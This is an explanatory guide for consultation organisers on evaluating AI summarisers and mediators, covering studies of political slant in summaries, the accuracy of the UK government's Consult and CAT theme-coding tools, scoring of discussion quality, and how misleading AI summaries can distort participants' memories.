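*When Bigger Isn't Better*, a 2026 study of news summaries by Huang and colleagues, tested 13 open models on 181 events covered by 742 articles. One test gave each model equal numbers of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. A balanced summary would devote a third of its content to each group. The table shows results for the smallest, a medium-sized and the largest model in each family.

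| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 1B | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

All 13 models under-represented the centre. Most leaned right, unlike the models in the tweet study, so organisers can't assume a slant will be to the left.

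Larger models were not reliably fairer, so size is evidently a poor substitute for testing the model one intends to use. Huang and colleagues recommend medium-sized models, based on five measures. Two of these assess political balance, and the others include neutral tone and how many of the people and organisations in the articles the summary mentions. The results for political balance are more mixed. Within each family, the gap between the most and least represented leanings was smallest for Gemma 12B, the smallest Llama model and the largest Qwen model. But Gemma 12B and Qwen 72B were the worst in their families at matching the mix of leanings in the articles.

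These results apply only loosely to deliberation. The researchers labelled each article by its publisher's reputation, so a factual report in a left-wing newspaper counts as left-wing. Consultation organisers can instead ask respondents for their political views. The classifier may also label too few sentences as centrist, and running it on the original articles would show whether it does. Finally, the test used only balanced input, which can miss a slant, as happened with GPT-2 Large on the tweets.

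### How each side's points are worded

A summary can give both sides equal space and still favour one of them. For example:

> Supporters point out that the air would be cleaner. Opponents claim that shops would lose deliveries.

When a summary uses "point out" for supporters and "claim" for opponents, it implies that the supporters are right and casts doubt on the opponents. To test for this, an evaluator can pair each point in the summary with the letters it came from, hide which side made it, and ask readers to rate how favourably each version presents it. The wording is slanted if ratings for one side's points consistently drop more from letter to summary than ratings for the other's.

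*When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) used an automated test to look for slanted vocabulary. Models wrote three summaries of each of 20,344 US news articles: one favourable to Democrats, one favourable to Republicans and an ordinary one with no instruction to take a side. The researchers identified words and phrases typical of the two partisan versions and looked for them in the ordinary one. The ordinary summaries leaned towards the Democrats, most of all on gun control and healthcare. An evaluator using this test on summaries of a consultation should also apply the word lists to the original responses, because a faithful summary will repeat any partisan language they contain.

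Huang and colleagues also checked whether news summaries kept the original articles' attitude towards the people and organisations mentioned most. Four fairness prompts barely improved this, although they did change how much space each political leaning got. A team that corrects the balance of points with a better prompt should therefore test separately whether the wording keeps the original attitude. The study's measure records only how far the attitude shifted, so it can't show which party benefited.

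### Miscounted preferences

An AI mediator that simulates a vote can be slanted even if its drafts are fair. Suppose 50 left-wing members prefer statement A and 50 right-wing members prefer statement B. If the model predicts the left-wing members' preferences correctly 80% of the time and the right-wing members' 65% of the time, it will count about 40 left-wing members and 17 or 18 right-wing members as supporters of A. The evenly split group then appears to prefer A by about 57 to 43.

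Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, found that all six models they tested predicted the policy choices of Brazilian liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists. They used 8,719 choices that 267 people had made between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. After training on half of the participants, the best model predicted the other half's choices correctly 77% of the time. The sample contained more liberals than conservatives, but the difference in accuracy persisted when the researchers trained on equal numbers of each.

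The models had only each participant's political orientation and demographic details. A mediator also has the member's written opinion, which might reduce the difference or, if one side writes less, increase it. The models were also small and dated from 2024 or earlier. To test a current mediator, organisers can ask members to rank a few of the candidate statements, then compare how accurately it predicted each side's rankings.

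### Why a political questionnaire can't settle the question

The best-known evidence of political bias in language models comes from asking them for their own opinions. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested models' responses to political statements in German and English, and found that larger models answered further to the left. In the news summaries above, the largest model in each family produced more right-leaning content than the smallest. The two studies used different models and measures, but the contrast is a good reason not to infer bias in summaries from bias in stated opinions, or vice versa.

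A model's answers to a political questionnaire do not establish whether its summaries will be slanted. The answers can draw only on what the model learned in training, whereas a summary is based on the contributions supplied to it. A model can accurately summarise views that differ from its questionnaire answers, just as a left-wing clerk can take accurate minutes of a Conservative meeting. A model that declines to answer any political question could still omit half of one side's arguments from a summary.

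Some tests are even more artificial. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave six models pairs of sentences identical except for the party or politician named, and asked which was more logically plausible. The models linked the US Democrats with positive descriptions 600 times and the Republicans 48 times. This shows strong associations, but the task offers no evidence for choosing either sentence.

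*IssueBench* (2025) is closer to ordinary use because it examines help with writing. On 20 US issues, all the models were closer to Democratic voters' positions than to Republican voters'. However, the models were composing their own text, not summarising what other people had said.

A model's own political leanings matter more when it has to add something to the contributions. An AI mediator may draw on those leanings when it invents a compromise, and so may a summariser that ignores part of its input. Running the system without the contributions, as in the earlier test, will also show which way it leans.

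### When one side perceives a bias

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for testing perceptions. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on disputed issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate AI answers to questions about those issues. Participants didn't know which model had written each answer.

Balanced answers, which gave each side one paragraph, had an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers had 0.60 from the conservative side and 0.72 from the liberal side. The ordinary answers of Claude, Gemini and Llama also had higher approval from liberals. Approval of Grok's ordinary answers was almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both figures were lower than those for the balanced answers.

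A gap in approval doesn't prove that a text is slanted. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. Asking people directly about bias doesn't solve this problem, because ratings of bias, fairness and approval were strongly correlated.

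The method was applied to answers to questions, not summaries, but it transfers easily to group statements, where the organiser wants to know whether members approve. For a summary, it would be better to ask members whether it reports their own side's case accurately. However, both sides could say yes even if the summary gives one of them far more space.

Real people should rate the text for slant. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested headlines that a model had reworded on both human and simulated participants. People rated headlines reframed for conservative readers as less biased, and the effect was larger among conservatives. But the models overestimated how well their changes worked.

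#### Warnings that the model favours the other party

People can also perceive a bias because someone told them to expect one. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation. Before it began, the researchers assigned participants at random to one of four conditions:

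- no message;
- a general notice that AI systems can be biased;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed;
- the same warning with details of political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

The details about Altman were true, but Democrats and Republicans saw different selections.

Among participants who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who saw the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share who abandoned the belief altogether was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People who saw the strongest warning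 wrote more and argued more during the conversation.

The model and its instructions were the same in every condition, so the experiment shows that perceived bias alone can change how people respond. An organiser who has removed every measurable slant from a mediator could still lose one side's trust after a hostile news story. The strongest warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This result is the most relevant to public consultations.

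The experiment doesn't show that people would reject a mediator's group statement. Most of the persuasive effect remained even after the strongest warning. GPT-4.1 was also trying to move individuals towards a view it had chosen, whereas a mediator drafts a text from the members' own opinions, and they can then criticise it and vote it down. Weaker persuasion isn't necessarily a loss in mediation, since organisers should want members to challenge a text they suspect of bias.

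The general notice made almost no difference to persuasion, although the data don't rule out a reduction of up to about a sixth. Organisers can probably be open about a system's limits without provoking the reaction that a partisan accusation does. Researchers could test how such an accusation would affect a mediator by showing the same warnings to randomly chosen groups before they read their group statements, then comparing endorsement by party.

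## Checking summaries of public consultations against the responses

A summary can treat every group equally and still be wrong about what people wrote. It might include an argument that nobody made, or say that 300 people raised a point when only 200 did. Official systems usually build a report in stages. Staff clean the responses, a model proposes themes and assigns each response to one or more of them, software counts the assignments, and a person or a model drafts the text. Each stage can introduce errors that are invisible in the finished report, so each needs its own check.

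### Cleaning the responses

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of the water industry in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, 96% of them through campaigns run by four organisations. One campaign sent in 970 responses based on a single template. Software that treats each of these as a separate response counts the same arguments 970 times, but deleting duplicates would leave only one of the 970 people in the count and can also remove a sentence that somebody added about their own river.

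The commission merged campaign answers with the rest only where the questions matched, and noted where they had increased the totals. It described the other campaign answers separately. An organiser can also count the themes with and without campaign responses to see whether their order changes. Comparing each campaign letter with the template shows what its sender added.

A few theme labels can't convey the dozens of separate points in a long technical submission. Local plans attract many of these submissions because developers and public bodies respond alongside residents, as MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) notes. The water commission had policy experts read such submissions individually.

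LOTI, which works with London councils on technology, reports in *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* that chatbots left some responses out of the analysis and assigned themes inconsistently from one query to the next. To catch omissions, staff can number every response at the start and check that every number appears in the output.

### Finding the themes

Merging topics is a common source of error in theme lists. According to DSIT, Consult generates topics, then groups similar ones and neutrally rewords any that express a stance. This makes opposing positions more likely to share a theme. Officials can still see the disagreement by counting supporters and opponents of the proposal separately within each theme.

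*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports missing themes in the Scottish trial on cosmetic procedures. Officials could label a response "Other" if it made a point that no theme covered. They used the label 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they removed the label "No reason given", so Consult had apparently overlooked a reason in the response. Some of the 793 labels were officials' mistakes, and some were for negative responses that fitted no other label.

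The officials later found most of the missing themes on Consult's original long list. The themes had dropped out as Consult condensed the list and the officials edited it over several rounds. The officials said they should have changed the AI's themes less. A simple safeguard is to compare the long list with the final one and write down a reason for each deletion.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a stricter test of theme-finding. The department built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and had rolled it out by April 2026, according to *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026). Human analysts had already listed 165 themes across 11 questions, and CAT found 75% of them. Half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human lists. However, a model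 judged the matches, and the test can't show whether the extra themes were invented or were real points the analysts had missed.

In live use, officials read a random sample of responses and then correct CAT's list. The department's calculator suggests a sample of 120 for a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, if at least 5% of responses mention each theme. The chance that a sample of n responses contains no mention of a theme is

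(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of all responses that mention it. For a theme at 5%, a sample of 120 has a 0.2% chance of missing it. For a theme that one person in 200 mentions, the chance is 55%, and officials would have to read about 600 responses to bring it down to 5%.

CAT therefore searches separately for rare points that could matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights". Its first list contained 90% of the insights on the final list. This is limited evidence that CAT finds most rare points, because officials could add only those they came across, and a small sample would contain few of them.

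### Precision, recall and a rare theme

Suppose 1,000 residents respond to the plan to close the high street to cars, and 20 of them mention people who cannot walk far. The tool applies this theme to ten responses, and six of those do mention it. Evaluators would calculate three scores:

- Precision is the share of the tool's labels that are correct, which is 6/10 or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of real mentions that the tool found, which is 6/20 or 0.30.
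- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.40.

The tool and a human coder would still agree on 98.2% of the responses, because both leave the theme off 976 of them. A tool that never used the theme would agree with the coder on 98.0%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

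The human applies the label to 2% of responses and the tool to 1%. If both applied it at random at these rates, they would agree on 97.04% of responses, so kappa is only 0.39.

The British evaluations calculate F1 for each response and then average the scores, which can also hide the loss. Suppose every resident also makes one other point, and the tool labels all of those correctly. The 18 responses that contain an error each score 0.67 and the other 982 score 1, so the average is 0.994, even though the tool missed 70% of the people who raised the problem of access. An evaluator therefore needs precision and recall for each theme as well as the average.

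Recall takes more work to measure because someone has to read responses that the tool did not assign to the theme. A random sample of 200 of these would contain only about three mentions of access. It is more efficient to search all the unassigned responses for words such as "wheelchair", "carer" and "walk", and read the matches first.

### How the tools compare with human coders

The table gives the average F1 scores for Consult and CAT. The Incubator for AI, a government unit, both built and evaluated Consult, and the Department for Transport and the Turing Institute both built and evaluated CAT.

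| Evaluation | Responses checked | Did coders start from the tool's labels? | F1, tool and coder | F1, two coders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | All, from about 2,200 respondents | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, Independent Water Commission | A sample | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 87,738 | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, test questions | 9,098 | No | 0.75 | Not reported |
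| CAT, live consultations | 720 | Yes | 0.93 | Not reported |

Coders who start from the tool's labels may leave some unchanged that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. CAT scored 0.93 when researchers corrected its labels and 0.75 when its labels were compared with those people had chosen independently. This tendency may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different questions and coders. But an organiser can't tell from the 0.93 score how often people would have chosen the same labels unaided.

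#### Is Consult closer to people than they are to each other?

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits, bases this claim on the 0.82 and 0.71 in the table. The design favours that result because the reviewers correct Consult's labels. Suppose Consult gives a response labels A and B, then one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer now differs from Consult by one label but from the other reviewer by two. Consult will tend to look closer to each reviewer than they are to each other, unless its mistakes are so obvious that both make the same corrections.

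The two scores also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. For a separate set of campaign responses, both comparisons come from the same phase. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, Consult's score against a single reviewer rose to 0.86. Better themes or a more lenient reviewer might explain the rise, but without a second reviewer there is no way to tell.

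The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* makes a similar comparison for the water commission. Consult matched at least one of two expert groups on 83% of responses, while the groups matched each other on 55%. Consult had two chances to match, so its agreement with each group separately is a fairer measure. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* gives those rates as 64% to 69%. These figures imply that both groups kept Consult's labels on about half of the responses and agreed on a different answer for roughly another 5%.

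#### How much human coders disagree

People who read the same response often label it differently, so perfect agreement is an unrealistic target. The Department for Transport had coding from several people for ten questions, and these coders agreed with each other on 92% of labels. Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 83%, because most themes don't apply to most responses. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.52. CAT agreed with the coders about as well as they agreed with each other, with 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.56.

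Most of the coders, however, were crowd workers. On the only question that trained researchers and CAT all coded independently, the two researchers had a kappa of 0.77 with each other, while CAT's kappa with human coding was 0.60. The researchers' figure comes from just 50 responses, so this is only weak evidence that CAT falls short of professionals. Verbal ratings of kappa don't help much here, because CAT's 0.71 on the full set of test questions counts as "substantial" on one common scale and "moderate" on a stricter one.

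A tool that matches the human rate of disagreement can still distort the results more, because different people's mistakes partly cancel out, while a model that misapplies a theme may do so in thousands of responses. On one Scottish question with ten themes, one theme accounted for 84 of the 148 labels that officials removed. But rewriting that theme's description might fix most of these errors at once.

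The errors don't appear to fall more heavily on particular groups, as far as the builders could test. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for respondents with a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those without. CAT showed no consistent difference by age, ethnicity or main language. But the CAT test used people from an online research panel, of whom only 11 were aged 70 or over and only seven had no formal qualifications, so it is weak evidence about people who struggle with written English.

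### Counting

On that Scottish question, Consult put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277, but the officials counted 250 for A and 329 for B. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three as unchanged, which is true of the themes but not of their order. A report based on Consult's counts would have named the wrong theme as the most common. Across all six questions, themes moved by about one place on average, and at most one theme per question moved by more than two places. The equivalent test for disability benefits left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, so it can't show what happened to rare ones.

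CAT gives each count a margin of error, calculated by drawing new samples from the responses 1,000 times. The margin shows how much the count might vary with a different set of respondents, but it doesn't account for wrong labels. For a count of 318, the margin would be at most 283 to 353, and the officials' count of 250 is well outside that range.

A better approach is to have people code a random sample without seeing the tool's labels, and then correct the count:

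corrected count = tool's count × precision / recall

In the high street example, the corrected count is 10 × 0.60 / 0.30 = 20, which is the true number. With a real sample, the recall estimate for a rare theme would be imprecise, so the corrected count needs its own margin of error.

The department had hoped to use the model's confidence scores to find doubtful labels. This failed because the scores were close to the maximum for every label tested, including the wrong ones. Confidence scores of this kind are therefore no substitute for checking a random sample of labels.

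Percentages also need the right denominator. In the water commission's report, 19% of the people who wrote in their own top priority mentioned nationalisation. That is about 69 people, or 4% of the 1,616 who answered the question. The commission labels the figure correctly, but a model condensing the report could easily write that 19% of respondents wanted nationalisation.

### Drafting the report

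F1 scores for theme labels don't measure whether the final text is faithful to the responses. With Consult and CAT, officials still write the report. ThemeFinder is the part of Consult that finds and assigns themes. According to the Incubator for AI, staff who used it on 800 responses about digital inclusion still had to read every response to write their report. That safeguard will weaken as consultations grow. The UK government plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response. For the water commission, experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which would be 1.6 seconds per response if spread over 50,000 responses.

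Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* describes a 2025 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where nearly 8,000 residents submitted 3,940 ideas and cast over a million votes on them. AI tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit, identified topics, sorted the ideas by topic, and summarised the ideas and votes for a public report. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that this saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected a better plan as a result. Neither figure measures whether the report's claims match what residents wrote.

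To find out, an evaluator can split a draft into separate claims and check each according to its type:

- For a quotation, search the responses for the exact words.
- For a number, recalculate it from the table of labels or votes.
- For a reason or an opinion, read the responses it supposedly comes from.
- For a word such as "most" or "several", compare it with a range fixed before drafting.

The transport department's guidance recommends "a dominant view was" over "47% of respondents felt", because people who answer a consultation aren't a representative sample of the public. That is a good reason not to present the 47% as public opinion, but vague wording makes errors harder to spot. Publishing the counts in an annex would avoid both problems.

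### Tracing each claim to its source

These checks are much quicker if every claim lists the ID numbers of the responses it is based on. The system has to store these numbers when it assigns themes and include them in the draft. A checker can then open the responses cited for "traders fear losing deliveries" and see whether traders wrote that or the model inferred it from general complaints about access.

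A link doesn't prove that the source supports the claim. *A citation isn't proof* (2026), a short training article, summarises a benchmark in which 14 models wrote research reports with citations to web pages. More than 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations, depending on the model, supported the sentence they were attached to. These rates may not carry over to consultation summaries, since summarising a closed set of responses may be easier than researching the web, but they are still a good reason to read the cited sources.

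Someone has to check a random sample of the summary's claims against the responses, and the sample size determines how low an error rate the check can establish. If a checker finds no unsupported claims among 60, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. A later version of Jigsaw's *Sensemaking tools* extracts quotations and has the model check its own work. That may catch some errors, but a model that misread a comment could misread it again.

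To find omissions, the checker has to pick responses at random and look for each of their points in the report. Tracing the report's sentences back to the responses can't reveal omissions, because a missing point has no sentence to trace. Starting from the responses tests the same thing as the representativeness scores discussed earlier, but it also shows the stage at which a point disappeared.

There is little direct evidence that traceability reduces errors. CAT's users liked being able to trace a theme back through the model's earlier drafts. Scottish officials found three example responses too few to judge a theme, and the developers raised the number to ten. Neither evaluation compared error rates with and without these features.

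### Letting participants correct the draft

Respondents know best what they meant, but the evaluations of the Scottish, disability benefits and transport consultations relied on officials, researchers and crowd workers to judge the labels. The closest evidence on involving respondents comes from the Habermas Machine, where groups preferred revisions that used their critiques to revisions made without the critiques. This shows that a model can make good use of participants' objections. However, people might prefer a revised group statement because they agree with it more, which doesn't show that their critiques would make a summary more accurate.

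The Scottish officials had regrets about their edits, which suggests that corrections can also make a summary worse. An organiser could test this by sending a random half of the draft sections to respondents for correction. Independent coders would then count the unsupported claims and missing points in both halves.

Most people won't read an 80-page report to find their own point, so officials could send each respondent the themes assigned to their response and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. Those who reply may be the most motivated, and a campaign could urge its supporters to claim a theme they never mentioned. Officials should therefore compare each correction with the original response and record any new argument separately.

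## Effects on the discussion, on opinions and on who has influence

A summary can accurately reflect a discussion in which nobody listened to anyone else. Evaluators therefore also need to examine how people talked to one another, why their opinions changed and whose views shaped the result.

### Scoring a discussion

One widely used measure is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for coding political debate. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons. A coder reads each contribution and scores it on several dimensions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, adapted the index for online chat:

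| Dimension | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives two complete arguments |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good or to the worst off |
| Respect for affected groups | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
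| Respect for others' proposals | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: mentions none | 3: says that one has value |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds a position | 2: offers a compromise on the issue |

A message's total is the sum of its scores, and a group's score is the average total of its relevant messages. In the high street discussion, "Just close it" would get about 2 points, leaving aside the content of the justification. A neighbour would get about 9 for writing, "I can see the shop needs its vans. But cars make the air by the school worse, so could we close the street after the morning deliveries?"

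The index has several weaknesses. It scores the form of an argument, so a false claim with complete reasoning scores higher than a true one without it. It also treats an illustration as an inferior reason. The man who describes his mother's walk to the chemist would get 1 out of 3 for justification, although the council may need that fact more than anything else in the discussion. Because the group score is an average over messages, it can stay high while one person writes most of them. And a message that mentions no counterargument scores 0 even if nobody has made one, so groups that agree tend to get lower scores.

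### Reflecting with a chatbot first

Li and colleagues used the index to test whether preparing with a chatbot improves a discussion. They gave 1,173 Americans a short briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They then randomly assigned participants to spend seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing answers to fixed questions or watching an unrelated video. Afterwards, participants discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in 391 groups of three, with no AI present.

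The chatbot had instructions to help people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was not allowed to argue for a side or praise anyone's position. The written questions prompted people to do the same three things.

Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that reflected unaided. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Unaided reflection made no detectable difference. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. The gain over the video groups was 0.23 points per message, or one extra step on one dimension in roughly every fourth message.

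It is unclear which aspect of the discussion improved. Li and colleagues made 21 comparisons on separate dimensions, and only one was significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. In that comparison, justifications were more complete after using the chatbot than after unaided reflection.

The gain came mostly from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it was 0.38 standard deviations over the video. In the other 88 groups it was close to zero, but with so few groups the margin of error includes a gain as large as the one in the divided groups. The chatbot may therefore still help when people agree.

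A more serious concern is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, conducted the reflections and scored the discussions. If participants picked up some of the chatbot's habits of expression, Gemma might have overrated their messages because it writes the same way. A second Google model gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88 across groups, but it may share those habits. Human raters scored a sample of 108 messages, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's. Agreement was good on justification (0.74), weaker on counterarguments (0.49) and almost absent on respect for groups (0.05), where nearly every message got the same score. The sample is too small to confirm a difference of 0.23 points between conditions. Confirming it would require people who don't know the condition to score many more of the discussions.

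### Adding the arguments nobody made

The index doesn't measure how many different arguments a group considers. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tried to increase that number with a bot. They ran two experiments in Britain, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered".

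When the bot was labelled "Moderator", groups raised about 10% more distinct arguments than control groups in the first experiment (16.2 against 14.7) and 13% more in the second (17.4 against 15.4). The increase was 8% when the bot was labelled "AI Moderator", but the difference between the two labels was not significant. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, it significantly affected the number of arguments each person made in the first experiment but not in the second.

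These counts exclude the bot's own messages but include people's replies to them. The bot supplied three arguments in each discussion, and the groups' totals rose by one or two. Participants may therefore have taken up its suggestions rather than thought of new arguments themselves. That would still help a group that had overlooked something important.

The bot didn't make participation more equal. In the second experiment, ratings of how well the discussion represented people's views fell by 0.19 standard deviations with either moderator label. Participants also thought opportunities to contribute were less equal, although their actual shares of the comments hadn't changed. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot interrupted short discussions with points that didn't always fit. Counting arguments alone would make the bot look successful despite these lower ratings.

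Whoever writes the list also decides which arguments the bot can identify as missing. A bot with a list of experts' arguments about town centres might raise air pollution and retail sales, but its list wouldn't include the fact that the only chemist is on the street under discussion.

### When a change of opinion is learning

People are supposed to change their minds in deliberation, so a shift in opinion is not necessarily a problem. It counts as learning if people moved because of facts and reasons that they would still accept after finding out how the system had selected those facts and reasons, and as steering if the direction depended on choices by the model or its designers that participants couldn't see. Surveys taken before and after the discussion can't distinguish learning from steering.

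In the reflection experiment, the chatbot seems to have made people reconsider earlier, but not more. During the seven minutes of preparation, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who reflected unaided and 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then moved more in the discussion that followed, and by the end the average change was almost the same in all three conditions, at 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The direction of change didn't differ between conditions either. The comparison groups matter because the early changes alone might have looked like steering. The result is less reassuring for an organiser who plans to hold a vote straight after the reflection, because there would be no discussion to even out the early differences.

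Four comparisons help to separate learning from steering:

- People who answer the same survey twice, with an unrelated task in between, show how much opinions drift anyway.
- People who get the same information, questions and time without the AI show what the AI adds.
- Groups with a human facilitator show whether opinions move in the same direction when no model is involved.
- Groups with a different model, or with the arguments in a different order, show whether the result depends on choices that ought not to matter.

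Li and colleagues included the first two. The virtual assembly that tested the Habermas Machine had none of them, so its parallel shifts in opinion are hard to interpret. Even with all four, models from different companies may lean the same way, so it helps to measure learning directly. Evaluators can test whether participants know more facts and can state their opponents' case better than before, and whether their new opinions last for some weeks.

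The argument bot chooses arguments at random, so researchers could also test whether people who happened to see more arguments in favour of AI ended up more favourable to it. The size of any such effect would show how much power whoever wrote the list of arguments has. The effect itself would not be a fault, since arguments ought to change minds.

A summary can also influence people by changing what they believe others think. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made readers see polarised social media threads as balanced. Showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers conform more to the majority. Officials need those percentages to understand a consultation, but participants who are still making up their minds may be better off seeing the reasons first and the percentages after they have voted.

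### When the summary changes people's memories

Organisers often rely on participants to catch errors in a summary, but the errors may change what participants remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading. Those who read the misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly.

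SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the paper's experiment. People read the summary a day or two after watching the video, and the researchers had edited the misleading version to name the wrong road sign. When asked to choose between a stop sign and a yield sign, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary were right, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, which is no better than guessing. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that knowing an AI had written the summary did not protect people from being misled.

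The gap of 39 percentage points may overstate the damage done by the false summary, because the accurate summary could have refreshed people's memories. Comparing both groups with one that read no summary would show how much of the gap came from the false summary.

The experiment resembles a meeting in one important way, since members of an assembly also read the summary a day or more after an event they witnessed. But nobody had a reason to care about a road sign in a short animation. The shopkeeper will surely remember that she spoke against the closure, and she will object if the summary gets this wrong. She is more likely to be misled about peripheral details, such as whether the group settled on eleven o'clock or noon, or whether a quiet neighbour supported the compromise. Participants can also compare memories, but this may not help if they have all read the same mistake.

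Evidence from written material is closer to the case of a meeting, although reading an article differs from taking part in a conversation. An article in the Deccan Herald describes research in which people who received misleading AI summaries of what they had read, or misleading chats about it, retained less of the true information and were less confident about what they did remember correctly.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno also had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise the videos, and 19 of the 20 summaries omitted the collision. Describing a silent event on video is a different task from condensing a transcript, so the result is weak evidence of how often meeting summaries go wrong.

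The memory result is a good reason to change how participants check a draft summary. They can write down the main points and decisions before they see it, ideally on the same day, and keep the transcript to settle disputes. People who sent written responses to a consultation are better protected, because they can reread what they wrote.

### Who has influence when agents do the talking

In human discussions, confident and high-status people tend to speak more. Having AI agents talk instead removes some of these inequalities but can create others. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a system similar to Habermolt, in which an agent interviews each person and then speaks for them. Another model, the Policy Writer, drafts the group's policy and revises it after each round.

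Anthis and colleagues first had the agents write policies in ordinary prose on behalf of simulated people. In all 1,000 deliberations, the agents agreed at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. To create real conflict, the researchers then asked the agents to divide a budget between four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. Anyone testing a mediator could use a similar task to check that agreement doesn't just come from vague wording.

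They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one a person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

where pᵢ is the percentage that the person would give to priority i and gᵢ is the percentage in the group's budget. Suppose a resident wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group decides on 25 for each. The differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying model. People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models tested, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue more analytically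 made no difference. With so many deliberations, even a small effect would be statistically significant, so the results are better evidence of each effect's direction than of its importance.

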